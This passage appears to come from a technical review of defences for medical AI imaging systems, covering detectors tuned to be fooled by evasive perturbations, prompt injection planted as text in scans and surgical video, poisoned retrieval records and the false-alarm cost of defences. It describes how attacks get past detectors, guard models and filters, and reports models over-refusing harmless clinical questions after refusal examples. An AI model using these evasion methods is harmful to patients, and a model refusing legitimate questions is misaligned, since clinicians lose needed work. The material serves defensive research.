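| Kernel density | 99.4 → 73.4 (13%) | 100 → 82.3 (51%) | 100 → 61.5 (23%) |
| Mahalanobis distance | 100 → 4.2 (0%) | 100 → 0 (0%) | 100 → 0 (0%) |
| LID | 99.6 → 73.2 (36%) | 100 → 49.1 (2%) | 100 → 49.3 (23%) |
| SVM | 99.8 → 23.1 (0%) | 100 → 5.8 (0%) | 100 → 75.5 (52%) |
| Neural network | 100 → 58.6 (8%) | 100 → 33.7 (0%) | Not reported |
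| Bayesian uncertainty | 61.9 → 35.9 (0%) | 49.2 → 26.2 (0%) | 100 → 43.7 (2%) |

Attacks with the hiding term still produced the chosen diagnosis for 99.5% of fundus photographs, 91% of chest X-rays and every CT scan. Kernel density on chest X-rays seems to be a partial exception to the collapse, since it still caught half of the images altered by PGD. But PGD was the attack it handled best, and it caught only between 8% and 16% of the images altered by three other attacks with the same hiding term.

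The exact figures may be unreliable. The published data splits imply that only about 220 fundus photographs, 320 chest X-rays and 75 CT scans were available to test the detectors. One chest X-ray result for the SVM, under a different attack, pairs an AUC of 9 with a detection rate of 47%, which is mathematically impossible. The main result still holds, because detection fell sharply across three kinds of scan and four attacks.

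This attacker knew the classifier's parameters but not which detector was in use, how it worked in detail or its parameters. The table therefore doesn't show the worst case. An attacker who also knew the detector could include its score directly in the attack's objective, as in the adaptive test described earlier.

Yao and colleagues compared their general hiding method with attacks aimed at a single detector. On fundus photographs, an attack aimed at the kernel density detector reduced that detector's AUC to 52, while general hiding reduced it to 74. However, the targeted attack left LID at 91 and the neural-network detector at 95, so a hospital running several detectors might still have caught it. General hiding weakened all of them at once. An attack aimed at LID left its AUC at 93, while general hiding reduced it to 78. A tester who had tried only the LID-specific attack would have greatly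 overestimated how well LID resists attack.

Attacks were harder to disguise on everyday photographs. On CIFAR-10, at a perturbation budget of 8/256, disguising them reduced the AUC of Mahalanobis distance only from 91 to 83. Ordinary attacks on medical classifiers were easier to detect, but attackers also had more room to disguise them.

### When altered images look too normal

An AUC below 50 means the detector tends to give altered images lower suspicion scores than clean ones. At 0, every altered image scores lower than every clean one. The altered X-rays were closer to the average than any clean X-ray in the test, as in the two-feature example, where M fell to 0.2.

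A defender could exploit this by reversing the rule, which would turn an AUC of 0 into 100 against this particular attack. The reversed rule would miss ordinary attacks, however, because they produce unusually large distances. A better option is to flag both extremes, for example any score below the 5th percentile or above the 95th percentile of clean scores.

Images that are too close to the average are easier to recognise when there are many features. With 100 independent features, clean images have an average M of 100 and nearly always fall between 60 and 140, so an image with M = 20 would stand out. A rule that rejects images whose M is either too low or too high would probably catch Yao and colleagues' hidden images when Mahalanobis distance is the measure, but they do not report testing one.

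A two-sided rule would help only until the attacker found out about it. The attacker could then aim for M = 100, the typical value, instead of the lowest possible value. The rule also doesn't help when the two sets of scores overlap so much that the AUC is near 50, as may be the case for LID on chest X-rays.

### An attacker without the classifier's parameters

Yao and colleagues also ran a test that was harder for the attacker, withholding the classifier's parameters but revealing the type of network. The attacker trained substitute networks and computed the altered images on those. The limit on the alterations was 4/256, four times as large as before.

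On fundus photographs, with a ResNet-50 network, hiding reduced the AUC of Mahalanobis distance from 100 to 9 and that of the neural-network detector from 100 to 44. But it also reduced the share of images that received the attacker's diagnosis from 83% to 68%.

On chest X-rays, keeping the parameters secret helped with ResNet-50 but made little difference with VGG-16, another common network. With ResNet-50, Mahalanobis distance still had an AUC of 86 and kernel density 89. With VGG-16, hiding reduced the AUC of Mahalanobis distance from 89 to 9, and the attack still succeeded on 89% of images.

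Even this attacker had an advantage many real attackers would lack, because the substitute networks were trained on the same data as the target. That is realistic for a classifier trained on a public dataset, but less so for one trained on a hospital's private scans.

In the same study, Yao and colleagues inserted synthetic lesions into clean images and found that their measure of unusual features could detect these images, with AUCs from 85 to almost 100. They present this as a promising way to find anomalies, but in a module meant to detect tampering, it would cause false alarms even without an attacker, possibly for patients with rare diseases or unusual anatomy.

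### Detectors built for vision-language models

A VLM that writes reports has no fixed list of classes, so a detector cannot simply compare an image with clean images of the same class. Developers have tried several other signals, but the results below all come from everyday images, not from medical VLMs.

One group of detectors examines the model's internal responses. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, measure how strongly a CLIP-style model matches an image to 70 general phrases about things such as animals, vehicles and food. A small network then checks for odd patterns in the matches and in how they change when the image is slightly shifted or blurred. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *PIP*, ask the VLM an irrelevant yes/no question, such as whether the picture contains a clock. They ignore the answer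 and use an SVM to examine how the model distributes its attention over the image as it begins to reply.

A second group of defences alters the image and checks how much the results change. *JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) queries the VLM about several altered copies and flags the input if the answers diverge. *VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026) saves time by first comparing only the numerical features of the original and ten altered copies. If these differ too much, the VLM describes every copy and VALD compares the descriptions. *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) presents CIDER, which removes noise from the image and checks whether its similarity to the user's question drops sharply.

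*MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) checks for altered images by having the VLM caption the input and an image generator draw a new picture from the caption. If the new picture differs too much from the original, the caption is probably wrong and the input may have been altered.

| Detector | Harm tested | Performance when the attack ignored the detector | Test with an attack meant to evade it |
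|---|---|---|---|
| Response profiles | Wrong labels | AUC of 90 to 100 | Average AUC of 79 and 84 on two datasets |
| PIP | Wrong answers | 96.5% caught at 8/255 and 38% at 2/255, with 1% false alarms | None |
| JailGuard | Forbidden or hijacked output | 32% to 94% caught, depending on the VLM | Discussed for altered text, not altered images |
| VALD | Wrong captions | 91% to 99.9% caught, with 4% to 7% false alarms | One attack that anticipates cropping |
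| CIDER | Forbidden output | About 80% caught, with a threshold set for 5% false alarms | Not part of this test |
| MirrorCheck | Wrong captions, answers or labels | 62% to 99% of clean and attacked images sorted correctly | Over 98% caught with seven or more encoders, on ten images |

The JailGuard range comes from tests by Xu and colleagues, who found JailGuard weakest with InstructBLIP and strongest with GPT-4V. They attribute this to differences in the models' safety training. If a model refuses a harmful request on some copies and complies on others, its answers diverge. An X-ray with a false finding contains nothing for the model to refuse, so its answers would not diverge in this way.

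The 80% for CIDER is based on 800 test cases, but these combined 160 harmful requests with ready-made adversarial images, which implies that Xu and colleagues used only five different images. CIDER also relies on the attacker having moved the image closer to the meaning of a harmful request, whereas a hospital's request to describe a chest X-ray is harmless and the same every time. Even so, when Fares and colleagues tested CIDER on attacks that caused wrong captions and answers, it classified 77% to 87% of images correctly, so it can also detect attacks that don't involve harmful requests.

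### How the VLM detectors fare against informed attackers

Vashagh and Razavi-Far compared their response-profile detector with kernel density, Mahalanobis distance, LID and a nearest-neighbour measure, all applied to CLIP's features. They tested each one against an attack designed to evade it, which is a fairer test than most. Average AUCs were 79 and 84 for response profiles and between 65 and 75 for the older measures. Against PGD on CIFAR-10, making the attack detector-aware lowered the AUC of response profiles from about 99 to 82. Vashagh and Razavi-Far give few details of the detector-aware attack, so a better one might lower the figures further.

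VALD's results show why a detector should not depend on a single kind of altered copy. One of the attacks tested, M-Attack, computes its perturbation over many crops of the image. When Kadvil and colleagues used only cropped copies, the final captions' similarity to the correct caption was 0.36, the same as with no defence. Mixing crops with masking, blurring and JPEG compression raised it to 0.67, close to the 0.72 scored on clean images. An attacker's obvious next step is to compute the perturbation over the whole mixture, but the evaluation includes no such attack.

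The adaptive test of MirrorCheck is more ambitious because the attacker had full access to the VLM, the image generators and the pool of encoders that compare the pictures, and averaged over the defence's random choices. But the test used only ten image-target pairs. Even if the detector had caught all ten, the true rate of missed attacks could be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level.

With seven encoders, MirrorCheck classified about 91% of images correctly under an ordinary attack, yet it caught over 98% of the attacks meant to evade it on the same VLM. The figures come from different images and aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is a warning sign, because attacks meant to evade detection should not normally be easier to detect. The attacker had to replace the step from written caption to image generator with a trained approximation, and a poor approximation could explain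 the result.

### What would change on medical images

The false-alarm rates measured on everyday images may not hold in a hospital. PIP flagged about 1% of clean images from COCO, the photograph collection used for its training, and about 10% of clean images from ImageNet, another collection. A change of attack cannot directly cause false alarms, which come only from clean images, although Zhang and colleagues give it as the reason for a 10% rate in one of their COCO tests. The higher rate on ImageNet suggests that the source of the images matters more, so a new scanner or a different patient population might cause a similar rise. Requiring suspicious responses to three irrelevant questions lowered the ImageNet rate to about 6%.

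PIP's weakness against small perturbations is also more serious in medicine. It caught only 38% of attacks at 2/255, and Ma and colleagues needed just 1/255 to defeat medical classifiers. Zhang and colleagues trained PIP only on perturbations of 8/255, so training it on smaller ones might help.

Some of the alterations used to make the copies would be unsuitable for scans. *JailGuard*'s mixture for images includes rotation by up to 180 degrees, and a VLM trained on upright chest X-rays may well describe a rotated one differently even if nobody has tampered with it. VALD's mild crops and blurs are safer, but they can remove a hairline fracture, and the descriptions would then disagree even though the original scan was untampered.

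When VALD flags an image, it has a language model merge the descriptions into one, leaving out details that appear in only a few of them, instead of rejecting the image. This works well when the attack has added a false object to one description, but it also risks deleting real findings. A lung nodule visible in the original and in three of the ten copies would probably be left out of the report. A hospital could avoid this by using VALD only as a detector and sending flagged scans to a radiologist.

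The greatest uncertainty is whether these methods would detect a small clinical change. The attacks on VALD and many of those on MirrorCheck were designed to make the model describe a completely different subject from the one in the photograph. In one of VALD's examples, an attack made the model describe a dog with a frisbee as a red fire hydrant. An attack on a radiology model might remove only the sentence about a collapsed lung from its report. General-purpose text comparison could easily rate the original and altered reports as nearly identical.

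MirrorCheck would have particular trouble with an attack that makes the model miss a finding. If the model falsely reported a normal chest, the image generator would draw a normal X-ray, which would look much like the original except for one small area. The method would need a generator trained on medical images and a comparison that gives enough weight to that area.

A useful medical test would therefore use pairs of reports that differ in a single finding, with some attacks that hide the finding and others that invent it. It should run on an open model such as MedGemma, with perturbation budgets that include 1/255 and 2/255 and an attack optimised to fool the detector as well as the model.

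## Screening for embedded instructions and poisoned records

An attacker who writes a false statement on a scan must keep it legible so that the VLM can read it. A defence against planted text therefore has to examine what the text says, whether it appears in the prompt, the image or a record that a RAG system retrieves.

### Why pixel defences leave writing intact

DiffPure's denoiser will probably rebuild black letters on a white border along with the anatomy. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the letters differ from their background by almost 1, which is about three times the standard deviation of the noise that DiffPure adds in its main setting (0.316). The DiffCAP results in the section on purification support this, since LLaVA kept about three-quarters of its accuracy on questions that required reading text in a photograph.

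The effect of these defences on faint writing is harder to predict. In the low-contrast images used in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, the text and its background are 17 brightness levels apart, about the same as the largest common perturbation budget. Rounding to 4 bits preserves that difference exactly, because the background moves from level 6 to 0 and the text from 23 to 17. DiffPure's noise would be about five times the contrast at any one pixel, so it might erase thin strokes and leave thick ones. Fading the text can also make the attack less effective. In *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026), a study of non-medical images, the success rate fell from 64% to 18% as the text blended further into the background.

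Ordinary text filters check typed text, such as the prompt and clinical notes, but miss words in a medical image. To catch these, a filter needs optical character recognition (OCR) software, which converts the pixels into characters. It also needs to extract the metadata fields and strip out invisible characters.

### 594 attacks on images of cancer

The oncology study tested four general-purpose VLMs on 18 images of confirmed cancers, including liver scans, tissue slides, endoscopy images and photographs of melanomas. Its 594 attacks used planted instructions meant to make the model describe the organ as healthy. The instruction was in the prompt, in the image itself or in another image sent just before it.

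| Model | Lesions missed, no injection | Lesions missed, with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Low-contrast text worked about as well as obvious text on GPT-4o and Reka Core. On Claude 3 Opus, the miss rate was 69% with obvious text but 14% with low-contrast text. The latter is below the 35% miss rate with no injection, which shows how much these rates vary in small subsets of the data.

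The researchers then tried three mitigations that leave the model's weights alone. The first added a sentence to the prompt reminding the model to behave ethically. The second gave the answer to a supervisor, another instance of the same model instructed to look for malicious content in the image. The third combined the two. None of them worked for Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core. The ethical reminder did help Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cutting successful injections from 35 of 54 scenarios (64.8%) to 15 (27.8%).

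The supervisor failed because it read the same image as the first model and had the same weaknesses, so the planted text could mislead it too. The ethical reminder takes almost no effort to add, but more than a quarter of the attacks still succeeded on the one model it helped. All four models date from 2024, though the MedGemma study found that newer models were still vulnerable to injection.

### False readouts in surgical video

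In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 100 short video clips. Four general-purpose VLMs had to detect bleeding, polyps or forgotten surgical items, identify the stage of an operation, or judge how well the surgeon was working. The attacks added a false statement to the prompt or a small caption to the corner of the video. The caption imitated the status line of a detection tool and gave the wrong result. The table shows average accuracy.

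| Model | No attack | False statement in prompt | Caption in first frame only | Caption in first half | Caption throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 45% | 71% | 54% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 26% | 61% | 29% | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 21% | 39% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-o4-mini-high | 65% | 21% | 44% | 30% | 24% |

Altering only the first frame of a video clip reduced Qwen's accuracy from 70% to 39%. A 30-second clip at 25 frames per second has 750 frames, so a screen that read one frame per second would inspect about 30 of them and could easily miss the altered one. The safest approach is to screen exactly the frames that the VLM receives.

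A surgeon watching the display might not notice a false message disguised as an equipment readout. In a smaller test on ten clips with visible bleeding, such a message reduced GPT-o4-mini-high's accuracy from 80% to 50%, the same as with the more obvious caption. The other three models resisted the disguised version better. False captions could also lead a model to report a finding that wasn't there. On clips with no bleeding, Qwen's accuracy fell from 70% to 3% when a caption said there was bleeding.

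With the caption shown throughout the clip, asking the models to reason step by step raised Qwen's accuracy on bleeding from 42% to 67% but lowered GPT-o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%. Zhang and colleagues suggest raising an alert when a model's intermediate observations contradict its conclusion. This would catch some attacks, because the models still described colour fairly accurately. But the caption also corrupted their descriptions of the amount and flow of blood, so the alert would miss the many wrong conclusions that matched those descriptions. Zhang and colleagues also propose checking video frames for embedded text before the model sees them, but they did not test this.

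### Reading the text before the model does

The most direct screen runs OCR on the image, then masks any text it finds or rejects the image. Masking all text is simple but risky because it also removes clinical information, such as measurements on ultrasound images, gas pressures on surgical displays, and left and right markers on X-rays. Without a side marker, a report could describe the wrong lung.

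*Devil in the Lens* (2026), which studies wearable cameras, also warns that discarding all text can harm performance. It describes a more selective screen called TaCo-Guard, which finds each piece of text with OCR, uses a language model to score from 0 to 1 how likely the piece is to be an adversarial instruction, and masks the suspicious ones.

Any such screen depends on its OCR software reading everything the VLM can read. The oncology study's composite images were 4457 × 2846 pixels, and some carried tiny text. A screen that shrank them to save time could miss text that the VLM could still read. Testers should therefore include faint and small text, and run OCR at full resolution and at more than one contrast setting. One missed line can be enough for an attack to succeed. In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) added one sentence to the top of non-medical images and got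 commercial VLMs to issue harmful commands to other software in at least 47% of attacks.

The OCR transcript should go only to the screen, because a hospital that also passes it to the VLM as helpful context could make an attack much more effective. In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) planted commands in non-medical documents that asked Qwen3-VL-8B to add a marker to its answer or change the answer's format. The model followed 71% of the commands when given the original text, 1% when given images of the same pages, and 42% when given an OCR transcript of those images.

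The same results suggest that converting typed material, such as referral letters, into page images before the VLM reads it can help protect against planted commands. In tests by Liu and colleagues, this made all six models less likely to follow the marker and formatting commands. GPT-5-nano's rate fell from over 70% to zero. But Qwen still followed commands to replace its whole answer with a fixed phrase 78% of the time, compared with 99% for typed text. Allowing the attacker up to eight differently worded commands also removed most of the benefit against the marker and formatting commands for Qwen and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, though not for GPT-5-nano.

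Page images can also make the text harder for a model to use. On questions that required combining two passages, Qwen's answer score fell from 59 to 37, although four of the other five models lost little or nothing. Summarising a patient's history from several letters also requires combining passages, so a hospital would need to test its own model before adopting this defence.

### Guards and second models

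Once the screen has the text, a classifier guard can judge it. This is a small model trained on examples of harmless text and known injections. It is fast and easy to install, but it mostly learns to recognise an attacker's instructions, so it may miss false text that contains none. The false captions in the surgical study, for example, only stated a result in the style of a routine display.

A medical screen could apply a stricter rule to images than to letters. Text in a scan should normally be a side marker, a label, a measurement or an equipment setting, so the screen could flag any wording that states a finding or a diagnosis. The rule would need exceptions because some equipment prints automated findings on the image. No study described here tests this rule, but it would target the content that causes the harm, whether or not the attacker includes an instruction.

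A second VLM can check inputs with more flexible judgement, but it is also another model that an attacker can mislead. When Liu and colleagues asked Qwen only to transcribe planted commands from typed text, it carried out 89 of 90 replacement commands instead of copying them. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite copied over 90% of the commands in page images, including many that it did not follow when answering questions. The checker should therefore be a different model from the one it protects, and testers should measure how often it follows the text it is meant to inspect.

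### Worked examples and over-refusal

A defender can also show the model how to behave by placing examples of good answers before each query. Xue, Abbasi-Asl and Pedarsani did this for two versions of LLaVA-Med, a medical VLM, in *Enhancing the Safety of Medical Vision-Language Models by Synthetic Demonstrations* (2025). Language models generated the examples, which avoided the cost of having clinicians write them. Some examples showed a refusal of a harmful request, such as help with insurance fraud, and others showed a helpful answer to an ordinary clinical question.

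The tests used 660 medical images, each with harmful and harmless questions. The table shows the effect of placing only refusal examples before the question.

| Refusal examples | Version 1: harmful requests answered | Version 1: harmless questions refused | Version 1.5: harmful requests answered | Version 1.5: harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 2% | 62% | 3% |
| 2 | 18% | 31% | 45% | 4% |
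| 4 | 13% | 23% | 43% | 5% |
| 16 | 33% | 6% | 47% | 5% |

With two examples, version 1 became much safer but refused nearly a third of legitimate questions, which would make it unusable in a clinic. The model still distinguished harmful from harmless requests to some degree, since a filter refusing at random would have to reject about 76% of harmless questions to cut harmful answers to 18%. Sixteen examples gave a more practical balance for version 1, while version 1.5 gained less protection but barely refused more often.

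Mixing example refusals with example helpful answers gives the defender finer control, but their order matters. Putting the refusals last made the model refuse most often, including when the question was harmless. Putting the helpful answers last gave almost no more protection than using no examples. Xue and colleagues chose a random order as a compromise. They identified refusals by looking for words such as "sorry", so a vague or useless reply could count as a successful attack.

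The method also made perturbed images less successful at getting the model to comply with harmful requests. The attack's loss stayed higher when refusal examples were present, which the researchers take as a sign that the examples make the attack harder to optimise. But the attack ran for at most 20 steps, and a longer one might reach the same loss as it does without the examples.

The tests of this defence used harmful requests, which the model should refuse. False findings written into a scan pose a different problem, because the radiologist's request for a report is proper. A defender could instead write examples in which the model ignores a false caption and describes the image, but Xue and colleagues did not test that.

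### Results against adaptive attackers

Two large non-medical evaluations tested these kinds of defences against attackers who knew about them. Nasr and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences for language models, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which the users themselves try to get forbidden output. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested defences for AI agents that operate websites. The attacks used pop-ups that looked routine but led to harmful actions, such as typing login details into a fake page. There were two agents, one that read the screen and the page's code and one that read only the screen.

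The table gives the success rates of adaptive attacks. With no defence in place, the unadapted web attacks succeeded 89% of the time against the first agent and 92% against the second.

| Kind of defence | Language models | Agent reading screen and code | Agent reading screen only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive prompts | Over 95% | 95–97% | 99% |
| Worked examples | Not tested | 95% | 70% |
| Classifiers and other detectors | 71% to over 90% | 81–96% | 78–97% |
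| Hidden test task (MELON) | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge | Not tested | Not tested |
| Guard comparing actions with the user's task | Not tested | 74% | 88% |

The lowest attack success rates came from worked examples on the screen-only web agent (70%), the text classifier PIGuard (71%) and the guard that compares each proposed action with the user's task (74%). None of these protects well, and their ranking depends on the agent. Worked examples gave no protection on the other agent, and the action guard also did much worse on one agent than on the other. Defensive prompts were consistently poor. Two of them had kept success rates as low as 1% against a fixed set of attacks before Nasr and colleagues adapted the attack.

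Three of the 12 language-model defences were not external because they retrained the model. They also failed, with attack success rates of 96% to 100%. Combining several detectors did not solve the problem. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors a useful but limited layer of defence because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks.

The web benchmark shows more clearly which attacks the detectors stop. On older test pages whose pop-ups openly stated a malicious aim, a detector called WARD stopped every attack on the agent that read the page's code. On the benchmark's routine-looking pop-ups, 87% to 89% of attacks on that agent succeeded despite WARD, even before the attacks were adapted to evade it. After the researchers retrained one version of WARD on these pages, it stopped all the unadapted attacks but also flagged 39% to 77% of harmless pop-ups of the same design.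 They report no test of the retrained detector against a newly adapted attack.

### How far these results apply to a hospital

Like a web agent, the VLM in a clinical pipeline receives a trusted request together with material that outsiders may have altered, and it has no reliable way to tell the two apart. Filters and defensive prompts would serve the same purpose in both settings, so there is little reason to expect a prompt that failed on a web agent to work much better on a model that writes medical reports.

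The action guard would be harder to transfer. It detects when an agent is about to do something the user did not ask for, such as granting a permission, and a VLM that drafts reports takes no such action. If an attack makes the VLM write "normal chest", that is still the kind of output the radiologist requested, so a check on the output's purpose would not flag it. The guard would be more relevant to a clinical agent that can order tests or edit records.

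Some differences favour the hospital. Text in scans is more predictable than text on websites, so a hospital can screen it more strictly. An attacker may also get less feedback. In the web benchmark, the attacker could try up to ten versions of each page and see how the defence responded, whereas someone who slips an altered scan into an archive may never see the report. This advantage is limited, however, because pages that Zhang and colleagues had adapted to one AI model also succeeded more than 80% of the time on two others without further changes. An attacker could therefore develop an injection on an open model and then use it against the hospital's model, as in a transfer attack with pixels.

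These success rates do not predict results in radiology, because the tasks and the definitions of success differ too much. A hospital should still ask a vendor for tests in which the attacker knew the screen's rules and wrote false findings as well as instructions.

### Filters for poisoned records

A RAG system also needs its database screened, because false statements may already be in it. Medusa attacks the query image instead, so a database filter would not detect it. Yang and colleagues tested seven filters on a collection of chest X-rays, using the CLIP retriever, against their own attack, M³Att, which inserts records that pair a perturbed image with a plausible false report.

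Two of the filters cluster images or reports and remove both groups of near-duplicates and outliers. A third compares each image with its report and removes pairs that match poorly. These three act before retrieval, and the other four act on the retrieved records. The table gives the share of queries for which the retriever returned at least one poisoned record.

| Filter | What it removes | 1 record retrieved | 3 retrieved | 5 retrieved |
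|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 33% | 61% | 76% |
| Image clustering | Near-duplicate or isolated images | 31% | 58% | 73% |
| Text clustering | Near-duplicate or isolated reports | 33% | 62% | 76% |
| Image-text consistency | Reports that match their image poorly | 30% | 51% | 58% |
| Perplexity | Reports with improbable wording | 31% | 63% | 74% |
| Anomaly detection | Records unlike the others retrieved | 30% | 62% | 74% |
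| High-score limit | Records unusually similar to the query | 25% | 59% | 70% |
| Low-score limit | Records too unlike the query | 33% | 59% | 73% |

Most of the filters made almost no difference. The main exception was the image-text consistency filter, which cut the share of queries that returned a poisoned record by 18 percentage points when the system retrieved five records, but by only 3 points when it retrieved one. With five records, more than half of queries still returned a poisoned one. Yang and colleagues describe the success rate as largely unchanged under the three filters that act before retrieval, which understates the 18-point drop. The study doesn't report how many genuine records each filter removed or how much the filters improved the final answers.

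### Why plausible records get through

Outlier filters rely on false records looking unusual, but M³Att makes its records look typical. Chest X-rays resemble one another, so their numerical features form dense clusters. The attack moves each poisoned image towards the centre of a cluster, where it is close to many possible queries and an outlier filter is least likely to flag it. The altered X-rays in the previous section that were closer to the average than any clean image exploited the same weakness.

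The attack also inserts only one record per cluster, 40 in all, so a filter that looks for near-duplicates finds none. A language model alters each report but keeps the normal clinical style. For example, it may make a finding sound less urgent or replace the diagnosis with one that looks similar on an X-ray. The fluent wording defeats the perplexity filter, and most of the report still fits the image, which weakens the consistency check.

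This kind of deception is easier in medicine because honest reports also disagree about severity and diagnosis. A filter strict enough to reject every debatable report would probably remove many genuine ones, including the reports on rare diseases that retrieval is particularly useful for finding.

People may also struggle to spot the false reports. Two PhD candidates in medicine tried to find the poisoned texts in a pool of 200. Their average F1 score, which combines the share of poisoned texts caught with the share of flagged texts that were poisoned, was 0.49 out of 1 when 20 texts were poisoned and 0.09 when two were. Much of that drop could be because the poisoned texts were rarer. A reader who always caught half of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the genuine ones would score about 0.51 in the first case and 0.16 in the second. The test had only two readers, neither described as a radiologist,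 so it is weak evidence of what an expert would notice with the image in view.

Yang and colleagues designed the attack with outlier detection in mind, but they do not report optimising the records against any particular filter's score or threshold. An attacker who knew about the image-text consistency check, for instance, could discard any draft record that failed it and try another.

Two other checks seem worth testing. The first is to count how often the system retrieves each record. In one example from the study, poisoning an image raised its appearances in the top five results from 0.01% of queries to 5%. The 40 poisoned records made up less than 1% of the database, so the database held more than 4,000 records, and an average record would appear in the top five for at most about 0.125% of queries. The poisoned image appeared at least 40 times as often as an average record. Some genuine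 images will also be retrieved unusually often, and an attacker could spread the effect over more records, but the counts are easy to keep and staff could use them to pick a short list of records to review.

The second is to apply the transformations or purifiers from earlier sections to images as they enter the database. M³Att relies on a perturbation of up to 16/255 to get its records retrieved, and the attack was clearly weaker when Yang and colleagues left it out. None of their filters altered the images. Purification would leave the false report in the database, but the retriever might select it less often. This defence would need the same adaptive test as any other that alters pixels.

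## Measuring the cost in false alarms, diagnostic detail and delay

Nearly all the images a hospital sends through a defence are unaltered, so its everyday drawbacks depend mainly on what it does to clean images.

### How many alerts are real

Suppose a radiology department receives 100,000 images a year and an attacker alters 10 of them. The department's detector catches 90% of altered images and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. Yao and colleagues reported their detection rates at this same false-alarm rate. The detector catches 9 altered images and flags 9,999 clean ones, so only about one alert in 1,100 is real.

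The table repeats the calculation for lower false-alarm rates, assuming that the detector still catches 9 altered images and that staff spend five minutes on each alert.

| False-alarm rate | False alerts a year | Share of alerts that are real | Alerts to check | Staff time a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,999 | 0.09% | 27 a day | 834 hours |
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.9% | 3 a day | 84 hours |
| 0.1% | 100 | 8% | 2 a week | 9 hours |

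At a 10% false-alarm rate, checking alerts would take nearly half of a full-time job, and staff would see a real one about every 40 days. They would probably start dismissing alerts without checking them. At 0.1%, they would get two alerts a week, about one in twelve of them real, which a department could manage.

A vendor cannot get from the first row to the last just by raising the detector's threshold, because the detector would then also miss more altered images. Hospitals should therefore ask for the detection rate at the false-alarm rate they can tolerate. Confirming a false-alarm rate as low as 0.1% requires many clean images. Even if a detector raised no false alarms on 3,000 of them, the tester could only conclude that the true rate was probably below 0.1%. The medical detector tests described earlier used at most a few hundred images.

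The false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is measured per image or per examination. A detector that scores each slice of a 300-slice CT scan separately, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per slice, would flag at least one slice in 26% of clean scans if its errors were independent. Errors on neighbouring slices tend to occur together, so the real figure would be lower, but vendors should still state the rate per examination.

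The figure of 10 altered images is an assumption, since nobody knows how often attackers alter scans. In a year with no attacks, every alert would be false. If an attacker altered 1,000 images, about 8% of alerts would be real even at a 10% false-alarm rate.

### What filters do to a wrist fracture

Transformations and purifiers raise no alerts, but they can remove signs of disease. Radiologists already face a similar problem when hospitals compress images to save storage. The American College of Radiology's *ACR–AAPM–SIIM Technical Standard for Electronic Practice of Medical Imaging* allows lossy compression, which discards information, only if the image remains good enough for the clinical task. It adds that the US Food and Drug Administration does not allow lossy compression for the final reading of mammograms.

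The acceptable level of compression depends on the image. The European Society of Radiology's *Usability of irreversible image compression in radiological imaging* (2011) lists national limits of 5:1 to 12:1 for CT scans of the head and 10:1 to 30:1 for chest X-rays.

These limits are for human readers, and a model may need detail whose loss people do not notice. The Canadian limits explicitly exclude computer-aided diagnosis, according to *Breaking Barriers in Emerging Biomedical Applications*. In Flint's (2012) reader study, *Determining optimal medical image compression*, physicians could not reliably tell JPEG images at quality 50 or above from the originals. On average, they considered images clinically compromised only when quality fell to about 23.

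A medical image classifier was more sensitive. In *Effects of Image Degradation on Deep Neural Network Classification*, Lin, Yoon and colleagues (2026) altered 640 wrist X-rays and gave them to a model that detects fractures of the scaphoid, a small wrist bone. Several of the alterations are also used as defences. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| Processing | Accuracy | Fractures missed, of 295 | False fractures, of 345 normal wrists |
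|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | 26 | 25 |
| JPEG, strength 50 | 86.9% | 54 | 30 |
| JPEG, strength 90 | 76.6% | 26 | 124 |
| Slight blur (1 pixel) | 84.2% | 27 | 74 |
| Grey noise (4 levels) | 84.2% | 36 | 65 |
| Whole image shrunk to 800 pixels wide | 85.2% | 34 | 61 |

Moderate JPEG compression doubled the number of missed fractures, while a slight blur tripled the number of false alarms. Accuracy alone would not show this difference. Sensitivity, the share of real fractures found, can also mislead on its own. With the strongest compression, it was the same as on the original images, but only because the model called far more wrists fractured.

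Lin and colleagues describe the model as surprisingly resilient to JPEG compression. Their discussion puts its accuracy above 81% at the strongest setting, but their results table gives 76.6%. They compressed and blurred small crops of 240 × 240 pixels, so the same settings might do less harm to a full-size image. The loss also varies by task. In *Evaluating JPEG2000 compression effects on prediction accuracy and storage efficiency*, a pilot study at one hospital, a tenfold compression setting changed a model's score on lung-cancer slides by less than 2%.

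### Purifiers can erase lesions or invent them

Researchers sometimes look for brain lesions by using a diffusion model to erase them on purpose. The review *Unsupervised Deep Generative Models for Anomaly Detection in Neuroimaging* (2025) describes how they train the model on healthy scans, then add noise to a patient's scan and use the model to remove the noise, as DiffPure does. Differences between the resulting "pseudo-healthy" image and the original suggest where the lesion is.

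The amount of noise affects how much of the lesion survives. *OpenMAP-HIE* (2026), a study of brain injury in newborns, reports that intermediate noise levels partly suppress a lesion while keeping enough of the patient's own anatomy. *The role of noise in denoising models for anomaly detection* (2023) found a trade-off between reconstructing detail and erasing abnormalities in brain MRI and CT. A purifier faces the same trade-off but needs to keep the abnormality.

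A purifier trained on both diseased and healthy scans should erase less than these models, and even models built to erase lesions often leave part of them behind. But the comparison shows that a purified scan that looks clean is no evidence that the disease is still visible.

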